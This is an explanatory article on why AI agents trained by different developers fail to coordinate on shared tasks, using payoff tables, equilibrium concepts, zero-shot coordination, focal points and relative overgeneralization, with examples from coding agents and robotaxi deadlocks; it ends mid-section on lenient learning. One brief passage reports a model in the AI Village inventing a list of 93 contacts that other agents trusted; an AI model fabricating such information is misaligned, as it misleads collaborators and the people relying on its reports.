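# When independently trained AI systems from different developers fail to coordinate

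## Agents that share a goal but were trained apart

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or steering a car. Most newer agents run on large language models. Several companies build agents, each training its own models, and these agents increasingly work on the same tasks. Even when they share a goal, they sometimes fail because the actions they choose are incompatible. Researchers on multi-agent learning have studied such failures since the 1990s and have precisely defined several of them.

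GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, is one place where agents from different companies meet. In February, GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's agent Claude and OpenAI's agent Codex alongside its own agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Pick your agent* says a customer can assign all three to one task. Agents already do a lot of work on the site. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) cites a dataset of over 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that five coding agents opened across 61,000 repositories.

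Suppose a team asks Claude to write a function that looks up customer records, and asks Codex to write the page that displays them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how two such jobs can go wrong. One agent's lookup function returns a list, whose items a program fetches by position, but the other agent's code expects a dictionary, whose items a program fetches by name. The edits do not overlap, so the version-control software merges them without reporting a conflict, and the page breaks when somebody opens it. Either format would have worked if both agents had used it. This is a simplified case, but *CooperBench* (2026) documents a real merge of two coding agents' work that reported no conflicts and lost one agent's additions.

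### Payoff tables and equilibria

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes such a situation with a payoff table. Each row is an action Claude might take, and each column is an action Codex might take. The number where a row and column meet is the payoff, a score for the result.

| | Codex's page expects a list | Codex's page expects a dictionary |
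|---|---|---|
| **Claude's function returns a list** | 10 | 0 |
| **Claude's function returns a dictionary** | 0 | 10 |

If Claude's function returns a list and Codex's page expects a dictionary, the payoff is 0. The payoff of 10 for success is arbitrary. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses the same four payoffs in a simple coordination game, with abstract actions instead of lists and dictionaries.

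A joint action is the combination of actions that all agents take at one moment, so this table contains four. Each cell holds a single number because both agents receive it, which makes this a common-interest game, one in which all agents succeed or fail together. Common interest requires identical goals, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from merely symmetric ones. Two members of a team that wins or loses as a team have identical goals, while two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals. Although Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, both agents in the repository work for the same team, and the page either opens or does not. In other settings, the agents' goals match only approximately. Two self-driving cars from different firms might each gain a little by getting ahead, but both would lose far more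 in a collision, and Hammond and colleagues treat such cases as close enough to common interest.

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other agent does. A joint action is an equilibrium if every agent's action is a best response to the rest, so that no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Both agents using a list is an equilibrium, because the payoff is 10 and would fall to 0 if either Claude or Codex switched alone. Both using a dictionary is an equilibrium for the same reason. The mismatched cells are not equilibria, because either agent could raise the payoff from 0 to 10 by switching.

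An equilibrium can still be a poor result. Suppose that lists work but make the page slow:

| | Codex's page expects a list | Codex's page expects a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude's function returns a list** | 5 | 0 |
| **Claude's function returns a dictionary** | 0 | 10 |

Two lists now yield only 5, but they are still an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone gets 0. Both agents have to switch at once to get 10. Claus and Boutilier call an equilibrium optimal if no other equilibrium has a greater value. The first table has two optimal equilibria and the second has one.

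Most tasks involve more than one choice, so we describe them with policies instead of the table. A policy is a rule that takes everything an agent has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Policies are still in equilibrium when no agent can raise the expected total payoff by changing only its own policy. Policies often rest on conventions, which are arbitrary shared rules that work only if everybody follows them. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints. Two agents that practise together may come to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left", but a newcomer would take it as information about colour.

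### How agents learn, and with whom

The older research mostly concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that have brought high rewards. Claus and Boutilier compared two kinds of learner that differ in what they record.

An independent learner keeps one estimate for each of its own actions and ignores what the other agent did. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, it updates its estimate *Q(a)* by the rule

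*Q(a)* ← *Q(a)* + α (*r* − *Q(a)*)

where α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one new result moves the estimate. Take the first table, a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0. The agent returns a list, the partner happens to expect one, and the estimate rises to 5. Next time the agent returns a list and the partner expects a dictionary, so the estimate falls to 2.5. The agent did the same thing twice, and nothing in its records explains why the results differed. If the partner goes on choosing at random, and the learning rate shrinks over time as it should, the estimates for both actions settle at 5.

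A joint-action learner sees what its partner did and keeps an estimate for each of the four cells. It also forecasts the partner's next choice from the frequencies of its past choices. If the partner has expected a list in seven rounds out of ten, returning a list is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and returning a dictionary is worth 3. Joint-action learning requires information that an agent may not have. Claus and Boutilier regard independent learning as appropriate when an agent does not know that others exist, cannot identify their actions or has no reason to think that they act strategically. For both kinds of learner, the partner's past behaviour is an imperfect guide to what it will do next, because the partner is learning too.

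It also matters which partners an agent learns with. In self-play, an agent trains or takes a test with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. In cross-play, its partners come from separate training. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, compute the cross-play score of two agents by letting them swap roles and taking the average:

cross-play score of A and B = ½ [ *J*(A in role 1, B in role 2) + *J*(B in role 1, A in role 2) ]

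Here *J* is the expected total payoff. Suppose agent A has learned to use lists whether it writes the function or the page, and agent B has learned to use dictionaries in both roles. By the first table, each scores a perfect 10 in self-play. Their cross-play score is ½ (0 + 0) = 0. A developer who tests an agent only with its own copies would see no sign of the problem.

"Cross-play" covers very different kinds of partners, which matters when comparing older and newer work. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) uses the term for agents that have the same designer and algorithm and differ only in how their separate training runs turned out. Hayler and colleagues also apply it to pairs of different language models, whose makers may have done almost everything differently.

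### How developers make a language-model agent

A frontier language model, one of the most capable at a given time, is trained in two steps. In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. In post-training, the developer trains it further on example answers, ratings by people or other models, and tasks with checkable results, until it follows instructions and uses tools well. These steps set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. To make an agent, someone then adds a prompt, the text that describes the task, and a scaffold or harness, the software that feeds the model its input and runs the tools it calls. The weights normally stay fixed during a task, so the agent learns about its partner from the text it is given. Researchers call this in-context learning.

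Developers' pretraining data overlap because they all draw on public text and code, and they know many of the same published methods. But they keep their weights and most of their post-training data private. Hayler and colleagues note that a provider may also optimise a model to work well with other instances of itself, for example as subagents inside one product. They think independent developers are unlikely to share specialised scaffolds.

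The prompt is easier to share, at least in part. GitHub (2026) gives Claude, Codex and Copilot access to the same code, history, issues and repository instructions on its platform. But creating a common set of instructions can take deliberate work. *Multi-Harness Agent Contract* (2026) is a design document from ras-commander, a software project that supports both Claude Code and Codex. The project made its AGENTS.md files the shared authority and kept separate CLAUDE.md files for loading instructions into Claude, so that the two agents would not end up with separate instruction systems.

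### Three situations that need separate treatment

Coordination research covers several problems that seem similar but differ in when the agents learn and what a designer can control.

| Situation | When learning takes place | What an agent can learn from | What a designer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners in the same game | Over many rounds, all agents at once | Its own actions and rewards | The learning method of each agent |
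| Zero-shot coordination | Before the agents meet, separately | Its own training, with no data on the partner | A training method that all designers can adopt |
| Ad hoc teamwork | Largely during the task | The behaviour of its teammates | One agent only |

Independent learners play the same game over many rounds without seeing each other's actions. They may eventually reach an optimal equilibrium, a worse one, or none.

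In zero-shot coordination, the agents finish training before they meet. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine several designers who build agents for tasks they do not know in advance. The designers cannot confer about their agents' strategies, but they can agree on a general way of training. Hu and colleagues mention self-driving cars from several firms, which have to deal with each other in new traffic situations every day. The agents meet once and have no time to revise their policies, but each may assume that its partner's designer prepared for the same problem.

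In ad hoc teamwork, agents must cooperate without any prior coordination. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, called for agents that can do this with many types of unfamiliar teammates. In the accompanying slides, Stone (2010) contrasts this with a "locker room agreement", a plan that a team settles before a match. Other people have programmed the teammates, possibly without considering newcomers, so one agent must do all the adapting, though it usually has time to watch how the others behave.

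Claude and Codex could fit more than one of these settings, depending on how the team runs them. If both start work at the same moment and neither sees the other's files, the situation resembles zero-shot coordination, although their developers may never have agreed on a training method for it. If Codex starts an hour later and reads the function that Claude has already written, it can adapt to it, as in ad hoc teamwork. Independent learning fits least well, because neither model's weights change during the job. It would fit better if both developers kept training their models on the results of joint work.

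### Coordination failure beside conflict and collusion

In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Conflict arises among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that some agent could improve on without making another worse off, so it covers both a war and the exhaustion of a shared fishery. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when pricing programs that should compete keep prices high together.

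The failures of Claude and Codex count as miscoordination in this scheme, but the report uses the term broadly. Under its definition, agents miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of the best result available to them. This includes incompatible strategies, difficulty working out whose action caused a good or bad outcome, and having too few interactions to learn from. Below, "coordination failure" means any poor joint result among agents with a common goal, and "miscoordination" means only that the agents pick their parts from different, equally good equilibria. In the first table, if one agent chooses a list and the other a dictionary, they miscoordinate in both senses. In the second table, two agents that settle on lists and get 5 when they could have had 10 miscoordinate only in the broad sense, since their choices match.

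Agents with a common goal sometimes fail because they agree too readily on something false. Such errors have little to do with fitting actions together, and payoff tables do little to explain them. In the AI Village, a project in which models from several companies work in a shared environment, an OpenAI model called o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents believed the list existed, and all of them lost more than eight hours to it, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

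Hammond and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect coordination failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Agents with identical goals have no motive to lie, so one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. A single message from Claude, "the function returns a dictionary", would have kept the page from breaking. But Hammond and colleagues add that agents need to know when to coordinate and on what, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar task. A common message protocol would let Claude send that message, but Claude would still have to notice that the format was undecided, and Codex would have to read the message before writing its own half.

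## Miscoordination between equally good conventions

The first table above shows the smallest game with this problem. The payoff is 10 if Claude and Codex use the same format and 0 if they do not. Both ways of matching have the same payoff, so an agent that knows the whole table still has to guess which format the other will use.

### Incompatible equilibria

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give a formal test for the problem. Take two equilibria, π and π̂. Write πᵢ for agent *i*'s part in the first and π₋ᵢ for the parts of all the other agents. The two equilibria are incompatible if, for some agent *i* whose part differs between them,

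*U*(π̂ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) < *U*(π)

where *U* is the expected long-term payoff. The left side is what the agents receive when agent *i* follows π̂ and everybody else follows π. If π is "both use lists" and π̂ is "both use dictionaries", the left side is 0 and the right side is 10, so the equilibria are incompatible.

Matignon and colleagues say that a game has a Pareto-selection problem when at least two of its optimal equilibria are incompatible. The game in the earlier table, where lists made the page slow, did not have this problem because only one of its two incompatible equilibria was optimal. The equilibria had payoffs of 5 and 10, so agents that knew the payoffs had a reason to choose dictionaries.

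The penalty game, which comes from Claus and Boutilier, shows when the problem appears and when it goes away. Each agent has three actions:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | *k* |
| **b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | *k* | 0 | 10 |

Here *a* and *c* can stand for two good data formats, and *b* for plain text, which works poorly. *k* is the payoff when one agent uses *a* and the other uses *c*. It might be 0 if mixing the formats only breaks the page, or −100 if it corrupts the customer records.

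As long as *k* is below 10, the game has two optimal equilibria, (a, a) and (c, c). Each agent can sensibly choose either a or c, but only two of the four resulting combinations are optimal. If each agent picks a or c at random, half of their attempts yield 10 and half yield *k*, so the average is (10 + *k*)/2.

Now suppose a free converter translates between the formats, so that *k* equals 10. All four combinations of a and c then yield 10. Each is an optimal equilibrium, and any mixture of them is also optimal, so the agents no longer need to coordinate.

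If *k* rises above 10, perhaps because holding the records in two formats provides a useful backup, the optimal equilibria become (a, c) and (c, a). The agents again have a coordination problem, but this time they have to choose different actions.

| *k* | Optimal joint actions | Average payoff when each agent picks a or c at random | Loss compared with the best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | (a, a), (c, c) | −45 | 55 |
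| 0 | (a, a), (c, c) | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | (a, a), (c, c) | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | all four | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | (a, c), (c, a) | 11 | 1 |

The formal test gives a yes or no answer, but the size of the loss varies continuously with *k*. At *k* = 9 the equilibria are incompatible, but the loss is barely noticeable. At *k* = −100 the loss is severe. A separate difficulty also arises there, because the mediocre action b starts to look attractive since it never leads to the penalty.

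Fulda and Ventura's *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* describes an "equilibrium selection problem" in much the same words as Matignon and colleagues, but its formula requires only that a game have more than one best joint action. By that formula, the game with *k* = 10 still has a problem, even though no combination of a and c can go wrong. Matignon and colleagues' test is better suited to the practical question of whether agents can miscoordinate.

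### The odds of matching by chance

Many tasks leave more than two conventions open. If *n* conventions are equally good and nothing distinguishes them, two agents that choose separately at random match with probability 1/*n*, because whichever convention the first agent picks, the second has a 1/*n* chance of picking the same one. With ten formats, they match one time in ten. The lever game, a common example in research on zero-shot coordination, is based on this calculation.

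One agent cannot improve these odds alone. If Codex picks at random among ten formats, Claude matches it one time in ten, whichever format Claude picks. Agreement becomes less likely with more agents or more decisions. Three agents that each pick at random among ten formats all agree one time in a hundred. Two agents that each answer five yes-or-no questions at random, such as whether dates begin with the month and whether numbering starts at 0, agree on all five with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

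Real agents have habits, which can raise or lower their chance of choosing the same convention. If Claude and Codex each use lists 90% of the time and dictionaries otherwise, they match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If Codex instead uses dictionaries 90% of the time, they match only 18% of the time, compared with 50% if both chose at random.

### How partners settle on a convention

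These odds don't apply to agents that learn together, because an early chance match changes what both do next. Take two independent learners that follow the update rule given earlier, with a learning rate of 0.5 and all estimates at 0. At first they choose at random and often mismatch, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves their estimates unchanged. When both first happen to use lists, each receives a reward of 10 and raises its estimate for lists to 5.

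What happens next depends on how the learners turn their estimates into choices. Claus and Boutilier use a rule called Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to *e*^(*Q*/*T*). *Q* is the learner's estimate for the action, and the temperature *T* sets how much the learner experiments. With *T* at 5, each learner now picks a list 73% of the time, so both use lists in 53% of rounds and both use dictionaries in 7%. Their next match will probably be on lists too, which will strengthen the habit. As the temperature falls, the learners stop experimenting and the habit becomes fixed.

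If the first match had been on dictionaries, the same steps would have led to dictionaries. Over 100 trials, Claus and Boutilier's learners reached each equilibrium about half the time. This kind of problem is mild for agents that learn together. When Matignon and colleagues ran five learning methods on the penalty game with *k* = 0, all five found an optimal joint action in every trial.

The agents need to act on what they learn while they are still learning. If both choose at random throughout, both actions have the same average payoff, as the earlier example showed. Claus and Boutilier point out that chance will still leave each agent with a slightly higher estimate for one action, and therefore a preference, but these preferences "need not be coordinated".

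Some learning methods include a rule for breaking ties. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, an agent remembers the best reward each action has brought. It changes its policy only when another action's best reward is higher than that of its current action. Suppose again that the first match is on lists. Both agents receive 10 at the same time and adopt lists. A later match on dictionaries also gives 10, which is no improvement, so they stay with lists. Matignon and colleagues call this rule a social convention. It works because both agents saw the same rewards in the same order.

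An outsider did not see those rewards. A second pair might learn the same game by the same method but settle on dictionaries, and its members would then fail to coordinate with members of the first pair, as in the earlier cross-play example. Over many such pairs, agents from different pairs match half the time. A newcomer who fully understood the payoffs and the learning method could still be unable to tell which convention a given pair uses, because that depended on a coincidence early in the pair's training.

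Fulda and Ventura call this kind of settling "emergent coordination". Their examples include a six-legged robot learning to walk and agents learning to push a box together. They also list remedies that do not depend on a shared past. A designer can change the task so that it has only one optimal solution, or can impose a convention, such as driving on the right, but must do either before the agents meet.

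### Focal points

People often match each other's choices without a shared past or an agreed rule. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people to name heads or tails, with success only if an unseen partner named the same side. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin. Schelling also asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where they would go to meet somebody in New York without having arranged a place. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station.

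Schelling called such answers focal points. A focal point stands out, so each person expects the other to choose it and to expect the same of them. This quality of standing out is called salience.

The philosopher David Lewis used this idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how a group can have conventions that nobody agreed on. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to follow it if others do. Some other regularity would have served just as well. Precedent is one source of salience, since a solution that worked last time stands out this time. But a precedent helps only those who know of it, so it is little use to agents from separate training runs.

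Salience depends on how people describe the options, which the payoff table leaves out. Heads and tails have the same payoff, but heads stands out partly because English speakers say it first. Agents that see different descriptions may therefore have different focal points. Suppose two agents must name the same animal, cat or dog, and both adopt the reasonable rule of choosing whichever comes first in the alphabet. An agent with English instructions names the cat, but an agent with German instructions names the dog, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so they fail to coordinate every time. Hayler and colleagues found that renaming the actions in a signalling game, or translating its description into German, changed some language models' choices although the payoffs stayed the same.

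Even with identical descriptions, more than one option can stand out. A list might seem the obvious format to a programmer because it is simpler, or a dictionary because its items have names. An agent then has to guess which reason its partner will go by, which is another coordination problem. Schelling's respondents had a lot in common to guide them, such as knowing that trains from New Haven to New York arrive at Grand Central. Visitors from elsewhere might well have chosen another meeting place.

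### When agents must take different roles

In some tasks, the agents succeed only if they choose differently. Suppose two cars meet on a street wide enough for only one. If both go, they block each other, and if both wait, neither gets through.

| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | 0 | 10 |
| **Car A waits** | 10 | 0 |

This is formally the matching game with car B's two columns swapped, and it has two incompatible optimal equilibria. Suppose that both cars run the same software, that the situation looks the same from either side, and that each car independently goes with probability *p*. They choose different actions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and the same action with probability 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). These probabilities add up to 1, so the more likely identical agents are to match, the less likely they are to divide roles.

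| Probability that each agent picks the first action | Success when they must match | Success when they must differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 42% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Two identical agents dividing two roles in a single attempt succeed at most 50% of the time, and only if they choose at random. If they always respond to the same situation in the same way, they fail every time. Larger groups succeed less often, since *n* agents picking at random among *n* roles fill every role with probability *n*!/*n*ⁿ, which is 22% for three agents and 9% for four.

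Repeated attempts help if the agents randomise. If two cars each toss a fair coin to decide whether to go or wait, they have about a 3% chance of still being stuck after five attempts. If each car waits 90% of the time, the chance is 37%. Cars that always wait stay stuck until something else changes.

Agents from different developers may do better than two copies of one agent, since their habits may complement each other. A car that goes 90% of the time and one that waits 90% of the time get through on 82% of first attempts. But two companies won't necessarily choose opposite habits. If both build cautious cars, the cars do about as well as two copies would.

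A more dependable solution uses a difference between the agents that both can see. Lewis discusses a telephone call that is cut off. If both people ring back, each finds the line busy, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. In Oberlin, Ohio, where local calls used to cut out after three minutes, residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rings back. Two cars could likewise agree that the one nearer a passing place reverses, or that the later arrival does. These rules sometimes pick different cars, so the agents have to settle on the same rule before they can divide the roles.

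### Deadlocks between driverless cars

Hayler and colleagues include a narrow tunnel among their test games because, they say, deployed cars such as those of Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, have had trouble breaking ties. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a TikTok video of one such case. Two Waymo cars meet head-on in a side street with room for only one of them, and both hesitate and repeatedly try to edge past each other. Two similar agents would behave this way if neither had a rule for deciding who should reverse. The video does not show what either car's software was computing, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

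Other videos of Waymo cars fit this pattern less well. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a November 2024 video of two Waymo cars stuck behind a delivery van. A third, apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, has stopped with a fourth behind it. Banafa, an AI expert, told the outlet that each car acts independently to stay safe and that too much caution in a tight spot can lead to indecision. A 21-second video reported by Miami New Times shows two Waymo cars motionless at a junction in Miami Beach, but it doesn't show enough to establish a cause. The standoff in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* followed a minor collision in which, according to Waymo, two of its cars touched at low speed while turning in a dead-end street.

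No deadlock between cars of different companies is well documented. The best candidate is an encounter in October 2026, when pedestrians filmed a Waymo car, a Tesla Cybercab and a vehicle from Amazon's Zoox facing one another. Herger (2026) posted the video in *First Robotaxi Triell* and remarked that such cars had learned to deal with human drivers and were now meeting one another. The fullest account, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, places the scene in a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. According to the person filming, the Waymo car kept creeping forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its way, and after several moves back and forth the street was still blocked.

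快科技 blames the lack of any way for different companies' cars to negotiate who goes first. That is plausible, but its account includes no statement from the companies and no data from the cars. If the description is accurate, the Waymo car and the Cybercab had taken different roles, one advancing and the other yielding. The obstacle may have been a lack of space.

A week later, a passenger in a Cybercab in Austin photographed a Waymo stopped nose to nose with it, while a second Waymo waited behind the Cybercab. But *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the passenger's explanation that the Waymo in front had turned into the wrong lane. By that account, the standoff began with one car's driving error, before the cars had to settle which one should yield.

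## Relative overgeneralization, or why the safe action wins on average

Miscoordination requires at least two equally good conventions, but agents can also fail when one joint action is clearly best. This happens when the best joint action works only if both agents play their exact parts, while a safer action does tolerably well whatever the partner does. Agents that judge their actions by average results tend to settle on the safer one.

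The penalty game has two optimal equilibria, but it already shows the effect when *k* is −100. Against a partner that picks among the three actions at random, a and c each average (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30, while b averages 2/3. Both agents therefore tend to drift towards b, where they get 2 instead of 10. Action b has the highest average whenever *k* is below −8.

### The averages in a three-action game

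Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define relative overgeneralization as a preference for a worse equilibrium over the best one, which arises because each agent's action in the worse equilibrium does better against arbitrary actions from its partner. If a belongs to the best equilibrium and c to the worse one, the condition is

Σⱼ *R*(a, *j*) < Σⱼ *R*(c, *j*)

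where *R*(a, *j*) is the payoff when the agent plays a and its partner plays *j*, and the sum runs over all the partner's actions.

Wei and Luke illustrate it with the following payoffs. The last column gives Claude's average if Codex picks at random.

| | Codex: a | Codex: b | Codex: c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude: a** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| **Claude: b** | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.67 |
| **Claude: c** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4.33 |

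Here action a might be a compact binary format that works only if both agents use it, while b and c are text formats so similar that a program written for one can mostly read the other. The best joint action is (a, a), with a payoff of 10, but a has the lowest average payoff and c the highest. (c, c) is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches from c while the other keeps using it gets 6 or 0 instead of 7.

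An independent learner's estimates settle near these averages while its partner is still exploring. As both agents explore less, they choose c more often, which makes c look even better. Once Codex plays c 60% of the time and the other actions 20% each, a is worth 2 to Claude and c is worth 5.4, so the gap has grown from 1 to 3.4.

Two agents that have settled on c do not clash. A second pair that learned the same game in the same way would probably settle on c too, since c has the best average payoff each time, and agents from different pairs would then also work well together. The self-play and cross-play scores would both be 7, so a developer comparing them would find no gap. To notice the problem, the developer would have to know that 10 was possible.

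Seeing the partner's actions does not solve the problem. A joint-action learner predicts its partner's choice from how often the partner has taken each action, so it arrives at much the same averages. Claus and Boutilier found that severe penalties push both kinds of learner towards the mediocre equilibrium of the penalty game.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier also devised a harder test, the climbing game, which later researchers have used many times:

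| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

Matignon and colleagues give these averages for an agent whose partner picks at random. The best action, a, has the lowest average. Action c has the highest by a wide margin because it is the only one that never risks the −30.

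In Claus and Boutilier's run, the two learners began by playing (c, c), which pays 5. This is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could get 6 by moving to b while agent 2 kept playing c. Agent 1 eventually did, and agent 2 followed because (b, b) pays 7. They stayed there because an agent that tries a alone sees the payoff fall from 7 to −30. They can reach (a, a), which pays 11, only by switching at the same moment.

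The game does not quite fit Wei and Luke's definition. The action with the best average leads the agents to (c, c), but they later leave it and stop at (b, b), an equilibrium whose actions have poor averages. The averages still steer both agents away from a at the start, though, and a series of small improvements then leads them to (b, b).

### How sure an agent must be of its partner

An agent does better with a if it is confident enough that its partner will play a as well. The break-even probability is how likely the partner must be to play its part before the risky action beats the safe one. For agent 1 in the climbing game, let *p* be the probability that agent 2 plays a, and suppose agent 2 otherwise chooses b and c equally often. Then

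value of a = 11*p* − 30(1 − *p*)/2 + 0(1 − *p*)/2 = 11*p* − 15(1 − *p*)

value of c = 0*p* + 0(1 − *p*)/2 + 5(1 − *p*)/2 = 2.5(1 − *p*)

These are equal when 11*p* = 17.5(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 17.5/28.5, or about 0.61. A partner that picks at random plays action *a* only a third of the time.

The break-even probability depends on what the partner plays when it does not play a. If the partner always plays c, a mismatch carries little penalty and the probability falls to 5/16, or 0.31. If the partner always plays b, the probability rises to 30/41, or 0.73. So an agent needs some idea of which mistakes its partner is likely to make, and how often.

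A game in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), shows how much the number of alternatives matters:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| **B** | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −6 | 0 | 0 |

If the partner chooses A with probability *p*, A is worth 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average and B or C is worth −6*p*, so A is the better choice only when *p* is above 2/5. A partner choosing at random picks A with probability 1/3, so both agents learn to avoid it.

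B and C are identical, so deleting C would not reduce what the agents can achieve. But a random partner would then choose A half the time, which is above 2/5, so A would have the better average. Adding copies of B has the opposite effect. With nine safe actions instead of two, a random partner would choose A only one time in ten. Real tasks usually offer many ways to play safe and few ways to carry out an ambitious joint plan, so the small tables may understate the problem.

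### Two actions, stag hunts and risk dominance

Wei and Luke observe that relative overgeneralization requires at least three actions per agent. To see why, suppose a symmetric common-interest game has only two actions, with a payoff of *x* for (a, a), *y* for (b, b) and *z* for either mismatch. Against a random partner, a averages (*x* + *z*)/2 and b averages (*y* + *z*)/2. Both averages include the same *z*, so a has the higher average whenever *x* is greater than *y*, however low *z* is.

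If the two mismatches have different payoffs, averaging can make one agent prefer b, but never both. Let *z*₁ be the payoff when only agent 1 plays a, and *z*₂ the payoff when only agent 2 does. Agent 1 prefers b if *y* + *z*₂ > *x* + *z*₁, and agent 2 prefers b if *y* + *z*₁ > *x* + *z*₂. Adding the two conditions gives *y* > *x*, which contradicts the assumption that (a, a) is best. With a third action, both agents can prefer c to a, because the mismatches involving a can then be worse than those involving c.

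Relative overgeneralization can occur with only two actions if each agent receives its own payoff. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each cell below gives the first hunter's payoff, then the second's.

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

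Each hunter gets 10 if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, while one who hunts hare gets 7 whatever the other does. Against a partner who chooses at random, hunting stag averages 5 and hunting hare 7. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag averages 10*p*, so it has the higher average only when *p* is above 0.7. A mismatch hurts only one of the hunters, so this is not a common-interest game. A similar situation could arise between coding agents if each developer rewarded its own agent for completing its own half of a job.

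In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the term "risk dominance" for the hare's advantage. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to a partner that chooses each action half the time. Hunting hares is risk-dominant here, while hunting the stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player a higher payoff. In a common-interest game with two actions and two equilibria, the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant as well.

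Relative overgeneralization extends the same comparison to more actions, and the extra actions can change the result. If the agents in Wei and Luke's game could use only a and c, a would average 5 and c would average 3.5, so (a, a) would be risk-dominant. Adding b gives c the higher average, even though b is never a better choice than c.

### Origins in evolutionary search

Researchers first studied this failure in cooperative coevolution, a method that breaks a problem into parts and evolves a separate population of candidate solutions for each part. To score a candidate, the algorithm combines it with candidates from the other populations and measures how well the combined solution works. Candidates with high scores produce the next generation.

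If the score is an average over many combinations, evolution favours parts that work passably with almost anything over parts that work excellently with the right match. Wei and Luke trace the concept to a 2004 study by Paul Wiegand, who showed that the averages draw populations towards a poor solution, rather than just trapping those already near it, even when the search contains a lot of randomness. The failure is common in this field because each population can contain enormously or infinitely many candidates, whereas standard tests of multi-agent reinforcement learning offered few actions.

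Liviu Panait, Wiegand and Luke worked on scoring a candidate by its best results rather than its average. In Wei and Luke's three-action game, the best results for a, b and c are 10, 6 and 7, so action a ranks first. Panait and colleagues later applied this idea to reinforcement learning.

### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learning

Several learning rules reduce the influence of bad results. Suppose an agent in the climbing game estimates the value of action a at 11, and its partner then experiments with b, producing a reward of −30. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the ordinary rule lowers the estimate by a tenth of the difference, to 6.9, which is already below the reward of 7 for (b, b).

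Optimistic learning ignores the bad result. Distributed Q-learning, described earlier, works this way, since it keeps only the best reward for each action:

*Q*(a) ← max(*Q*(a), *r*)

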